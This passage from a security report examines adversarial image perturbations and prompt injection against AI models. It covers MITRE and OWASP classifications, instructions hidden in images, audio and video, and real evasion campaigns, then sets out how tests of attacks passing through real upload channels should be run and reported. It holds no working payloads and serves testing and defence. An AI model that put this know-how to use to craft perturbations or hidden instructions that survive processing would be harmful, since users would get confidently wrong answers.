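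The July 2026 release of MITRE's catalogue has a similar division. Its entry on crafting adversarial data has only the label "Predictive AI". The entry on attacks through the physical environment also covers generative AI and agents, and the entry on indirect prompt injection explicitly includes multimedia. Filtering the catalogue for generative AI therefore returns the entries that cover printed signs and faint text, but not the one on perturbed images.

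MITRE also grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, in rising order of real-world use. Editing an input by hand counts as realized. Methods that calculate a perturbation, with or without access to the model, count as demonstrated, as do physical access and indirect prompt injection. That grade now looks low for indirect injection through text, since Barracuda described a live email campaign in October.

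In NIST's examples, criminals also prefer simple edits. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence, and the attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than calculated perturbations. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, using methods that included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A threat model should include crude edits like these, which are large enough that recompression is unlikely to undo them.

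OWASP (2026) published its current list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models in August. Prompt injection is again first, and according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video. A vote by practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 recorded incidents count for the other quarter. Based on the incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the list.

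OWASP attributes the gap to security teams' efforts to stop these attacks. That may be true of text, but it is a weak explanation for images if, as Invicti also writes, hidden instructions in images, audio and video are mostly undefended. The small number of recorded incidents could then mean either that there were few attacks or that nobody recognised them, and we can't tell which from the figures.

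A perturbation without instructions would probably appear in incident records as misinformation, if at all, because the visible result is a confident wrong answer. OWASP ranks misinformation seventh, up from ninth, and it ranked much higher in the incident data than among practitioners. For the chatbot and the glasses, misinformation may be more relevant than the top-ranked entry.

### What a test of a channel should report

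A useful test sends images through the real channel and records the date, the route, the device or app, and the model version. Testers who can only simulate the channel should compare their simulation with files or photographs that have been through the real one.

The attacker in the test should know about the processing and have a chance to prepare for it, as Vassilev and colleagues recommend for tests of any new defence. The report should state the attacker's access to the model, the perturbation budget and the number of attempts, including discarded ones.

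Results before and after the channel should come from the same images and be compared image by image, because overall rates can misstate survival. Suppose 80 of 100 images work before processing and 65 work after it, so survival appears to be 81%. If five of those 65 worked only after processing, as some of the pictures prepared for Facebook did, then only 60 of the original 80 survived, or 75%. The overall rates don't show those five, and a scan of the uploaded files could miss them.

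A test should send unaltered images through the same channel to measure how much the processing lowers normal accuracy and how often the "attack" result occurs without an attack. The 2023 Facebook study used a real platform and a prepared attacker but published no such results. Han and colleagues reported normal accuracy, but they simulated the compression and did not describe a version of the attack prepared for it.

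Testers should report how many attempts were independent, not just the total number of photographs or video frames. If none of 59 independent images succeeds, the true success rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 5%, an attacker with 14 independent tries would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.
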